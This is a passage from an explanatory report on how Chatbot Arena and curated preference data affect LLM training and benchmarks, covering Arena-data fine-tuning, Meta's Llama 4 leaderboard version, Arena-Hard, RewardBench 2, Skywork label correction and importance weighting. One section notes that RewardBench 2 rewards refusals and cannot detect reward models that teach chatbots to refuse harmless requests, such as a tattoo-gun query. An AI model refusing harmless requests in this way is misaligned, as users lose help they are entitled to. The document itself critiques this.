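
| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Equivalent Elo gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
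| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The paper's much-quoted 112% gain is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which took the model from clearly worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to about equal. Most of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data, which added about 154 Elo points, compared with 50 for the next 40%.

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the first jump, but it is harder to rule out for the second. Singh and colleagues did not try to find the best mix or training settings, and they regard the gains as a lower bound on what a company could achieve.

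### Is the gain specific to the Arena?

The paper's main text describes a slight decline in MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, while an appendix calls the three scores very similar. The appendix's description fits the scores better. If Arena data were reducing the model's knowledge, the 70% version should have scored lowest, but it scored 1.5 points higher than the 30% version.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points. The 2.1-point drop at 30% is probably too large to come from the choice of questions alone, although the 0.6-point drop at 70% could. But the researchers trained each version only once, and a second run on the same mix might score a point or so higher or lower.

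An unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that the gain is limited to the Arena. A model can get better at explaining, planning and writing without learning more law or chemistry, and a multiple-choice test would show little of that improvement. To find out whether the gain carries over, the researchers would have needed to test the model on open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena.

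The gain could also come from better replies, regardless of who wrote the prompts. A model trained on battles imitates the chatbots that took part in them, and some of those chatbots may have written better replies than the ones in Cohere's collection.

The amount of training was fixed, so adding Arena data also meant removing other data. Cohere's collection focuses on particular skills and may contain few ordinary conversations. If so, the first version was at a disadvantage in any test of open-ended replies, and conversations from another chatbot might have helped just as much.

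Finally, the judge may have favoured the replies for their style. Language models that judge replies can be biased towards long answers and neat formatting, both of which are common in Arena battles. The experiment also doesn't show what a reward model would learn from Arena visitors' votes, because it used no human votes and didn't train a reward model.

These explanations make different predictions:

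| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned what Arena visitors tend to ask | Train one version on Arena prompts and another on WildChat prompts, with one chatbot writing all the replies | Each version does best on its own kind of prompt |
| The Arena replies were better examples | Have one chatbot rewrite the replies in both parts of the original mix | Most of the gain disappears |
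| The judge preferred the style | Adjust the scores for length and formatting | The gain shrinks |
| The model got better at open-ended requests in general | Collect human votes on prompts from other sites | The gain remains |

Arena-Hard 2.0 already provides some of these tests, with 500 hard prompts, mostly on software engineering and math, and 250 creative-writing prompts. A gain on only one of the two sets would suggest that gains depend on the subject. Researchers can also score responses with style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports results with and without the adjustment, while *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports only unadjusted results, to match the numbers that other developers publish.

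The second paper also uses IFBench, which has 294 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words, so an attractive style can't raise the score. IFBench keeps its test instructions separate from those available for training, so a model can't score well just by having practised the same instructions.

### What the Arena's operators replied

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects the claim that Arena data can raise a model's performance on Chatbot Arena by 112%. The figure comes from Arena-Hard, which LMArena calls "not representative of Chatbot Arena" because it uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, with no human labels.

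They are right that the experiment didn't measure performance on the live site. But the paper's abstract attributes the 112% to Arena-Hard, which the Arena's own team built to predict the site's rankings. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the effect of one training choice, especially if that choice makes replies more appealing to the judge. Training on Arena data would probably have improved performance on the live site, but by an unknown amount.

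Singh and colleagues kept the 112% figure and the conclusion about overfitting in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, and Arena still has the same response on its website. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment.

The operators also argue that any substantial increase in a model's Arena score must come from a substantial improvement in the model. But even a real improvement on Arena visitors' prompts may not help people who ask other things.

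Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes training on the test set, like a student who has seen the exam paper, from training on the test task, like a student who practises on similar questions. He considers training on the test task legitimate, and thinks it becomes unfair only when some companies have far more practice material than others. He therefore proposes that Chatbot Arena release all its data.

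That would make the competition fairer, but it could also encourage every developer to tune its models to the same prompt mix, which wouldn't help users whose prompts are different. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts that a high rank means only that the site's community likes a model, and leaves readers to decide how much that matters.

### Llama 4 had two versions

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That score ranked second on the leaderboard. The downloadable version was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

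LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Llama 4 model was a customised version optimised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which its replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual and often used emoticons. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets.

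The case is strong evidence that a developer can change a model's rank by changing how it replies. Visitors to the same site judged both versions within weeks of each other, so a shift in the prompt mix is very unlikely to explain a gap of 30 places. The ranks exaggerate the gap, though, because many models had almost the same score.

It is less clear how much of the difference was style. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of its lead over the released version. The rest may come from aspects of style that the adjustment misses, such as a cheerful tone, from better answers, or both.

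Selection could also have contributed. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private Meta models on the site before the launch. If the true Arena scores of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best version would on average be about 40 points above the mean. A company that could identify it would gain those points without training on any Arena prompts. LMArena's much smaller estimate, about 11 points after 50 tests, includes only the gain from lucky votes, not from real differences between versions.

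None of this shows whether the experimental version was better or worse at other tasks. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary published at the time, criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result. Because Meta didn't release it, outsiders couldn't run it on other tests. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the benchmark results in Meta's technical documentation.

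The published results for Maverick on long texts don't fill this gap, because there are none for the experimental version. On stories of 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Arena's length limit would have hidden such a weakness.

Researchers could make a better comparison using the 2,000 published battles. They could send the same prompts to the released model, have new voters choose blind between the two versions' replies, and sort the votes by topic. If the experimental version won by a similar margin on coding, cooking and history, its advantage would not depend much on what visitors asked. If it won mainly on casual requests, its advantage would depend on both its style and the mix of prompts.

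### Fine-tuning on LMSYS-Chat-1M

An older experiment found gains on both general knowledge and open-ended questions. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made two models by fine-tuning Llama2-7B, a base model not yet trained as a chatbot, on different sets of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained HighQuality-7B on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For Upvote-7B, they used users' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models.

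The comparison models were Vicuna-7B, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations, and Meta's chat version of the base model. MT-bench scores are out of 10.

| Model | Tokens used for fine-tuning | MMLU | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B (base) | none | 42.4% | 3.95 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | not given | 45.8% | 6.27 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 49.8% | 6.17 |
| HighQuality-7B | 33 million | 47.7% | 6.03 |
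| Upvote-7B | 19 million | 45.0% | 5.86 |

HighQuality-7B came close to Vicuna-7B with less than a tenth as much training text. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the prompts in the two collections were of similar quality.

This doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues' MMLU result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with a base model, and fine-tuning on almost any reasonable set of instructions and answers might have improved how the base model handled test questions. Singh and colleagues compared three fine-tuned models, so their results depend only on what was in the fine-tuning data.

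HighQuality-7B, which was trained on replies from commercial chatbots, scored 2.7 points higher on MMLU and 0.17 higher on MT-bench than Upvote-7B. The prompts for both models came from the same website, which suggests that the replies affected the scores. But HighQuality-7B also had more training text, and people may have asked commercial models different things, so the replies may not account for the whole gap.

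The scores may also be too high. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M might contain questions from both tests. Some visitors presumably tested the models with questions from published benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning from WildChat

Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they planned to train, write new replies, so that it would not copy a stronger chatbot's. They then created preference comparisons in two ways.

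One method uses the feedback in people's follow-up messages. If someone asks for an essay and then complains that it has no statistics, the model rewrites the essay with statistics and is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. About 27% of user messages in WildChat contain such feedback. The other method generates 64 replies to a user's prompt, and a separate reward model scores them using a summary of what that user liked in earlier conversations. The model is then trained to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest.

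Each method had a comparison version that used WildChat prompts but ignored the individual user. For the first method, the model wrote a fresh reply without seeing the complaint. For the second, the reward model scored replies without the summary.

| Training on WildChat prompts | Held-out WildChat conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
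| Rewrites without user feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewrites with user feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Rewards without the user summary | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4% |
| Rewards with the user summary | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3% |

The WildChat column shows the share of replies that OpenAI's o3 model preferred to ChatGPT's original ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged the other two tests, which use prompts from outside the training data and include no information about individual users.

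All four methods improved on all three tests, so training on WildChat prompts helped beyond WildChat. Arena-Hard scores more than doubled without any Arena battles in the training data, so a large gain on that test doesn't require Arena data. These scores aren't comparable with Singh and colleagues' win rates because the judges and opponents differ.

The gains from information about the individual user carried over much less. This information added 5.7 points to the first method's score on WildChat conversations and 3.4 points to the second's, but changed scores on the other two tests by at most 1.2 points.

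Every method in the table used WildChat prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether curated prompts would have worked better or worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rewriting method lagged on the standard tests because WildChat's multi-turn conversations differ from those tests' single, difficult prompts. This may be part of the reason, but the reward-based methods scored much higher with prompts from the same source. Their prompts came from a high-quality pool, and their training used a separate reward model. Either could explain the difference.

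Language models judged all the tests in the table, so the style of the replies may have raised these scores too. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, so longer replies alone don't explain the gain on that test. Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 50 replies each. The human judges preferred the two user-based methods to the original model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They saw only WildChat conversations, so this result confirms the improvement only on prompts like those used in training.

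The paper also reports that average accuracy on four math, science and general reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% for a model trained on simulated conversations instead of WildChat. The researchers found no public collection of real conversations about complex reasoning, so they simulated users who pointed out which step of a math solution was wrong. The gain is evidence that this kind of feedback can help beyond math, but it doesn't show that training on the questions people choose to ask a chatbot will improve its reasoning.

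Jin and colleagues got much larger gains from real conversations when they filtered the rewrites for quality. The gains were around 20 points with filtering, but only 2.5 points on the WildChat test and 3.3 points on the average of the two standard tests without it. Conversations from 1,268 people also produced better results on the WildChat test than a similar amount of data from ten people.

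## What does curating prompts fix, and what does it cost?

With careful curation, 500 prompts and a language-model judge can nearly reproduce a ranking based on human votes, at least for difficult requests in English. Curation also lets researchers pick questions for which they can establish a right answer. But the results cover fewer of the things people ask and depend on the curator's idea of a good prompt. For training data, the best evidence supports correcting the labels, which record which reply was judged better in each comparison. There is much less evidence about which prompts to choose.

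Projects curate different things. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how its team built Arena-Hard, the test on which Singh and colleagues measured their 112% gain. Members of that team used the same criteria to define Chatbot Arena's hard-prompts category. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that the company Skywork AI trained on a cleaned-up collection of public preference comparisons.

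| Project | Prompts | Replies | Who or what decides which reply is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-prompts category | Selected | Kept from the original battles | Chatbot Arena visitors |
| Arena-Hard | Selected | Newly generated | A language model |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly selected, some edited or newly written | Generated, then selected | Correctness, as judged by programs, language models and researchers |
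| Skywork-Reward-V2 | From public datasets | From public datasets | Existing labels, which people and language models kept, dropped or reversed |

### Seven criteria for a hard prompt

Li and colleagues define a hard prompt using seven yes-or-no questions. The last column shows how often a language model answered yes across 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts.

| Criterion | Does the prompt... | Share of prompts |
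|---|---|---|
| Specificity | ask for a well-defined output? | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | test knowledge of a particular field? | 63.4% |
| Complexity | have several parts or levels? | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | require the model to analyse and solve a problem? | 34.9% |
| Creativity | call for a creative approach? | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | need a precise and correct answer? | 39.0% |
| Real-world application | relate to practical use? | 87.9% |

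A prompt scores one point for each criterion it meets, and the average score is about 3.4. In the examples that Li and colleagues published with the hard-prompts category, "what is cake" scores one, a request for the start of a story about a man who travels to the 1930s with an iPhone scores three, and a request for a lettuce fertiliser recipe with exact quantities scores six.

To build Arena-Hard, the researchers started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics with HDBSCAN, the algorithm that also produced PRISM's topics. GPT-4-Turbo then scored each prompt, and the researchers discarded prompts that scored below six and whole topics that averaged below five. More than 500 topics remained. The researchers picked 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each.

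Scoring the prompts cost about $500, and would have cost about $45 with Llama 3 70B. The 500 expert-written science questions in the GPQA test cost over $120,000. To check the scores, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's labels for 200 prompts with the majority label from three other language models and found 85.6% agreement. This shows that language models apply the criteria fairly consistently, but not that people would find the same prompts hard.

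Llama 3 70B labelled over a million Arena prompts for the hard-prompts category, and about 20% scored six or more. The small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model performed about as well as an early GPT-4 on the English leaderboard but much worse than it on hard prompts. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3 70B won less often as prompts got harder.

### Can 500 prompts reproduce the Arena's ranking?

In Arena-Hard, every model answers all 500 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo first answers each prompt itself, then compares the model's reply with one from an older version of GPT-4. It judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, in case it favours whichever reply comes first. Testing a model costs about $20.

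Li and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with the ranking from human votes. They define agreement as:

agreement = (S − D) / N

Here N is the number of pairs of models, S is the number of pairs that both rankings confidently put in the same order, and D is the number they confidently put in opposite orders. "Confidently" means the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap.

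Arena-Hard's agreement with the English leaderboard was 90.9%, compared with 26.6% for MT-bench. These figures can't follow the definition exactly, because human votes confidently separated only 85.8% of the 190 pairs, and agreement could not exceed that percentage if N included every pair. N probably included only the pairs that the votes separated.

They also tested random samples of prompts, as well as Wild-Hard, a set of 250 prompts they selected from WildChat in much the same way. The Arena-Hard figures below are lower than 90.9% because GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair only once in this comparison.

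| Prompts | Agreement with human ranking | Pairs of models separated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 84.2% | 80.5% | 0.95 |
| 500 random Arena prompts | 57.5% | 74.7% | 0.65 |
| Another 500 random Arena prompts | 66.1% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| Wild-Hard | 88.6% | 86.7% | 0.92 |
| 250 random WildChat prompts | 36.4% | 75.6% | 0.46 |

Arena-Hard predicted the site's ranking better than a random sample of Arena prompts did, even though the random sample should resemble the site's prompt mix more closely. Noise explains only part of this, since the random prompts separated almost as many pairs of models as Arena-Hard did. They often put the models in a different order from the voters'.

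Curation may help partly by removing prompts that language models judge badly. GPT-4-Turbo's verdict will often match a human visitor's on which of two programs works, but may differ on which of two greetings is friendlier. If this explanation is right, curation would matter less when people vote. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but they did find that agreement on the same 500 prompts varied widely with the judge, from 84.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama 3 70B.

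Wild-Hard's result suggests that the source of the prompts matters less than how researchers select them. Its prompts came from a different site, but it predicted the Arena's ranking about as well as Arena-Hard did.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, which Singh and colleagues also cite. That figure comes from a comparison with the English hard-prompts leaderboard, whose prompts passed the same seven criteria. This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for human voters on hard prompts, but it doesn't show that Arena-Hard predicts people's preferences on other prompts.

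Selecting prompts also does not remove the judge's biases. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

### How RewardBench 2 gets its right answers

Many older tests of reward models reuse prompts from popular chatbot benchmarks, so a model can do well partly because its developers trained or tuned it on similar material. Malik and colleagues wanted to test reward models on prompts that developers hadn't already used, so they took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased WildChat conversations.

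The researchers sorted the pool by quality and topic before cutting it to 1,865 prompts, and made sure none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations.

| Part of the test | Prompts | Source | The right reply... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Users | answers the question asked |
| Factuality | 475 | Users | has no factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot | declines at least part of the request |
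| Math | 183 | Users | reaches the correct result |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Users, with an added instruction | follows the added instruction |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers | is any of several correct answers |

In every part except ties, a reward model must pick the one right reply out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers produced many of the wrong replies deliberately. For the factuality part, they told some models to include subtle errors. GPT-4o then labelled replies as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude picked the most accurate reply in each set of four. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of cases where the two models disagreed.

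For the focus part, they used a language model to change each question slightly, then collected answers to the changed version. One user asked about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one of the wrong replies describes the environmental effects of the bombings.

These methods give clearer labels than a vote between two acceptable answers, but they also make the test less like ordinary use, even when a user wrote the original prompt. For example, one user asked where the word "politics" comes from, and the researchers added an instruction to end every sentence with an emoji so that a program could check the reply.

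The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing collection of requests that a chatbot should not simply fulfil. Malik and colleagues left out four of its categories: subjective matters, underspecified requests, requests that treat the chatbot as human, and requests for things it can't do, such as handling images. They excluded these because people disagree about how a chatbot should respond to them. They checked every remaining example by hand.

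### Does a high score lead to a better chatbot?

RewardBench 2 scores predict fairly well how useful a reward model is for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had a small chatbot write 16 replies to each question in seven published tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select the best reply. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of its selected replies was 0.87.

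Six of the seven tests use questions whose answers a program can check, such as math problems and trivia. Only AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests, so the 0.87 is weak evidence about ordinary conversation. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak chatbot, because stronger ones got so many answers right that it hardly mattered which reply a reward model picked.

The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning method. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

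| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Chatbot's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the chatbot, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different model family | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low RewardBench 2 score was a useful warning, but above about 50, higher-scoring reward models didn't produce better chatbots. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, barely improved the chatbot, while one that scored 49.8 raised the chatbot's score to 60.2. Among the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and chatbot score was about −0.7. This is mainly because the highest scorers were built on Llama 8B Instruct, while the chatbot came from the Tulu family.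 Other reward-model tests showed a similar mismatch.

The two reward models with different training prompts learned only from an earlier Skywork dataset, whereas the prompts in the PPO run came from the Tulu dataset. A reward model trained on both datasets led to a chatbot score of 60.4, about 2 to 3 points higher than with those two. So it may help to train a reward model on prompts like those the chatbot will practise on, even if the reward model's test score hardly changes. But the two datasets also differ in size, replies and labels, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

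Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and adapt it to their own chatbot. They warn against simply downloading the top-ranked model.

### Correcting the labels

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They mostly checked labels, and they wrote no new prompts or replies.

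The first stage covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds. A language model described what the user probably wanted in each conversation and wrote guidelines for judging the replies. People then checked some of the comparisons using search engines and other tools, while language models labelled others. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-checked ones.

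They then looked for more comparisons like those the reward model did poorly on. For each comparison it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar ones. For each one it got right with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a right answer at 60% confidence led to four more comparisons and a right answer at 95% led to one. This step also changes the prompt mix by adding more of whatever the reward model gets wrong.

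In the second stage, the researchers automatically filtered the remaining millions of comparisons. They kept a comparison if its label matched the reward model's ranking, and sent most of the others to language models for a new judgement. As another check, they used a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels.

Curation made a large difference. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons gave no improvement over the starting model, while adding filtered ones kept raising the average score on several reward-model tests. Most of the improvement in the first round came from the human checks:

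| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting dataset | 71.0 |
| Plus comparisons that people checked unaided | 71.4 |
| Plus comparisons checked with the guidelines | 72.1 |
| Plus comparisons checked with the guidelines and search tools | 74.2 |

In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of comparisons they had discarded, so that the losing reply became the winner. Adding these comparisons to the training data raised the final model's average over seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably wrong, at least by the standards of those tests, because swapping them should not have helped if the main problem had been the discarded prompts or replies. The researchers didn't check the reversed labels any further.

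The benefits extended to prompts people chose themselves. On a set of about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million comparisons predicted the vote correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models in the paper's main comparison. A project can therefore keep the prompts people chose and still gain a lot by improving the labels. But the new model also had far more training data than most of the models it was compared with, so cleaner labels don't explain the whole improvement.

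### The criteria favour technical questions

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven criteria may favour technical prompts. The scoring rule makes this almost inevitable, because a prompt must meet at least six criteria to qualify, and four of the seven are domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Every qualifying prompt must therefore meet at least three of those four. A request for a wedding toast could be specific, creative and useful in real life and still score only three points.

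The selected topics fit this pattern. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while advice on flirting by text message scored low. Arena-Hard 2.0 partly corrects the imbalance with separate creative-writing prompts.

The criteria suit their purpose. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to judge how well each prompt can assess "the capabilities of advanced AI assistants". In three pairs of models, the stronger model's lead became clearer as the prompts' scores rose, so the selected prompts help to tell models apart. But a prompt that reveals little about a model's abilities can still matter to the person who sent it.

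RewardBench 2's safety prompts also reflect a judgement about what makes a good reply. In one example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark's correct answer is to refuse because of the risk of infection. Many people would prefer a guide to reducing the risk. Every safety question has one reply that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score. The safety score therefore can't detect a reward model that would teach a chatbot to refuse harmless requests. Pasch found that many refusals on Chatbot Arena were of this kind.

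### Ordinary and vague requests disappear

Requiring prompts to meet at least six of the seven criteria removes about 82% of the 75,000 scored Arena prompts. About 43% of the prompts fail the specificity criterion, so they qualify only if they meet all six others. Arena-Hard also excludes follow-up questions and prompts in languages other than English.

RewardBench 2 drops underspecified requests from its safety part because people disagree about the right response. This is reasonable for a test that needs one correct answer. But people send chatbots messages like "make this better", and the chatbot has to decide whether to guess what they mean or ask. A test without such prompts doesn't measure how well chatbots make that choice.

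Curation also changes the mix of topics among the prompts that qualify. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each selected topic, so a topic with 2,000 suitable prompts counts as much as one with 20. This helps a developer find weaknesses in rare subjects and prevents a few popular ones from dominating the score. But a developer who uses the average score to decide what to improve could favor rare requests at the expense of common ones.

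### Fixed tests wear out

A fixed set of prompts can become less useful even if it never leaks into training data. Developers may repeatedly adjust their models to score better on it, or models may improve until nearly all of them do well. The history of RewardBench offers some evidence of repeated adjustment.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new test is harder and offers four replies instead of two, so the drop alone doesn't show that developers had overfitted to the old one. A more telling result is that scores on the two tests were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained. They take this as a sign that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

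Liu and colleagues also found that as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other tests didn't consistently improve. Of the top 20 reward models on the original RewardBench, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data, so their high scores reflected little independent progress.

Scores on RewardBench 2 have also risen quickly. Malik and colleagues write in their introduction that leading models score below 40% on precise instructions, but a results table in the same paper includes a Skywork model that scored 66.3%. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on four tests, including RewardBench 2, for a system that uses a language model to write new judging criteria for each pair of replies. The team developed the system's general guidelines on about 2,000 other comparisons and kept the four tests separate,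 which prevents direct leakage. But if researchers keep publishing the methods that score well on the same 1,865 prompts, the field can still gradually adapt to those prompts. This is an argument about incentives, and the high scores may equally reflect better reward models.

MT-bench, for example, no longer distinguishes models well. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it separated only 22.6% of model pairs with statistical confidence, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. MT-bench's small size is part of the reason.

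Researchers can replace old prompts with new ones, and automatic selection makes this easy. However, scores on the new set can't be compared with the old scores until someone retests the earlier models on the new prompts, and some of those models may no longer be available.

### Judging other people's questions

People who write their own prompts know what they wanted and usually have some reason to care about the answer. Someone judging replies to a prepared question about tax law or jazz harmony may have no interest in the subject and no idea which reply is right, so they may choose the longer or more confident one. This is a plausible drawback of curated prompts, but none of these projects measured it by having the same people judge replies to their own prompts and to assigned ones.

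Liu and colleagues' experiment with human checks provides some indirect evidence that judging a stranger's conversation unaided is difficult. People who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points. With guidelines and search tools, they improved it by 3.2 points. However, the people who wrote the prompts might have needed the same tools to check facts.

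Under the guidelines, people are supposed to judge a reply by a language model's interpretation of what the user wanted, not by their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. Their automatic filter could make the problem worse, because it can drop a comparison when the label conflicts with the preferences the reward models have learned from everyone else. A person who prefers blunt, two-line answers may then have their votes removed as if they were mistakes.

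## Can reweighting or mixed collection correct the skew?

Reweighting and mixed collection can each correct part of the skew. Reweighting works when a dataset has enough comparisons on every topic that matters and its prompts on each topic resemble those in the intended use. It can't supply prompts that nobody sent. Mixed collection, which also asks people for some prompts on assigned topics, fills those gaps and usually loses less precision than reweighting. Both methods require someone to first choose the target mix of prompts, which the data don't determine.

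### Importance weighting

The standard correction is importance weighting, which gives each comparison on topic k the weight:

wₖ = qₖ / pₖ

Here qₖ is the topic's share of the target mix and pₖ is its share of the data. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, 80% on coding prompts and 20% on casual questions. A company wants results for an app where coding makes up 20% of prompts. Each coding comparison gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each casual one gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The 8,000 coding comparisons now count as 2,000, and the 2,000 casual ones count as 8,000.

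The weights still add up to 10,000, but the result is less precise because most of it now depends on 2,000 comparisons. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, this is 10,000² / (8,000 × 0.25² + 2,000 × 4²) = 100,000,000 / 32,500, or about 3,077. The correction costs more than two-thirds of the data, and standard errors become 1.8 times as large. A project that knows the shares can work out this cost before it collects anything, because the formula simplifies to:

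n_eff = n / Σ(qₖ² / pₖ)

The precision lost to reweighting rises steeply for rare topics. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that queries in the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena prompts. If a company's target mix were half SQL, each SQL comparison would need a weight of 83, and 10,000 Arena comparisons would give only about as much precision as 240 drawn from the target mix.

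Operators would correct a leaderboard by applying the weights to the votes when they fit the models' scores, and developers would correct a reward model by multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight. In the earlier example, where the reward model could learn only one value for length, weighting would change that value from +0.67 to −0.21. The model would then prefer shorter replies and be right 55% of the time in the app instead of 45%. A model with separate values for coding and casual questions would be right 64% of the time without any weights. Weighting therefore helps a model that is too limited to fit each kind of question separately, but a model that can do so gains little from weighting, which still makes its estimates noisier.

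A topic's share also depends on whether it is measured in prompts or tokens. *RM-OPD* (2026) applies the same ratio to reward models that write out a judgement before choosing a reply. Judgements are longer in some subjects than in others, so equal numbers of prompts can produce unequal amounts of training text. If judgements average 300 tokens in math and 100 in writing, math supplies 75% of the tokens. Giving the two subjects equal influence then requires weights of 0.67 for math and 2 for writing.

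### What weights leave uncorrected

If a topic has no data, pₖ is zero and the formula is undefined. Software may hide this problem. *RM-OPD* computes its weights on small batches and, when a topic is missing from a batch, divides that topic's share among the others. This does little harm if the topic appears in the next batch, but if it never appears, the developer ends up with a different target mix from the one they chose.

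Reweighting also depends on how the topics are defined. Suppose 90% of the writing prompts on a site ask for fiction and 10% ask for business letters, and a model wins 60% of battles on fiction and 40% on letters. It wins 58% of all writing battles. An office that needs only letters could give "writing" more weight, but the model's win rate for that topic would still be 58% instead of the 40% it gets on letters. Splitting the topic in two would fix this, though each part would have fewer votes.

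Some evidence suggests that finer or different groupings help. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) reviews experiments on pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of general text. Researchers in those experiments got better models when they regrouped the text by topic and format instead of by source. For Arena votes, the choice of grouping may not matter much. Jung and colleagues repeated their topic analysis with between 100 and 600 clusters and checked which prompts fell into the categories whose rankings differed most or least from the overall ranking. The repeated analyses agreed on 86% of prompts.

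Even a well-defined topic contains only the prompts that visitors chose to send. A hobbyist may ask for a clever solution to a programming puzzle, while a professional pastes in 300 lines of somebody else's code and asks why it crashes. Both are coding prompts, but giving the puzzles a weight of 4 makes them count four times as much without adding any debugging prompts. Topic weights also don't change who voted. Importance weighting is exact only if the prompts within each topic, and people's preferences on them, are the same in the data and in the intended use.

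### Learning weights from examples of the target

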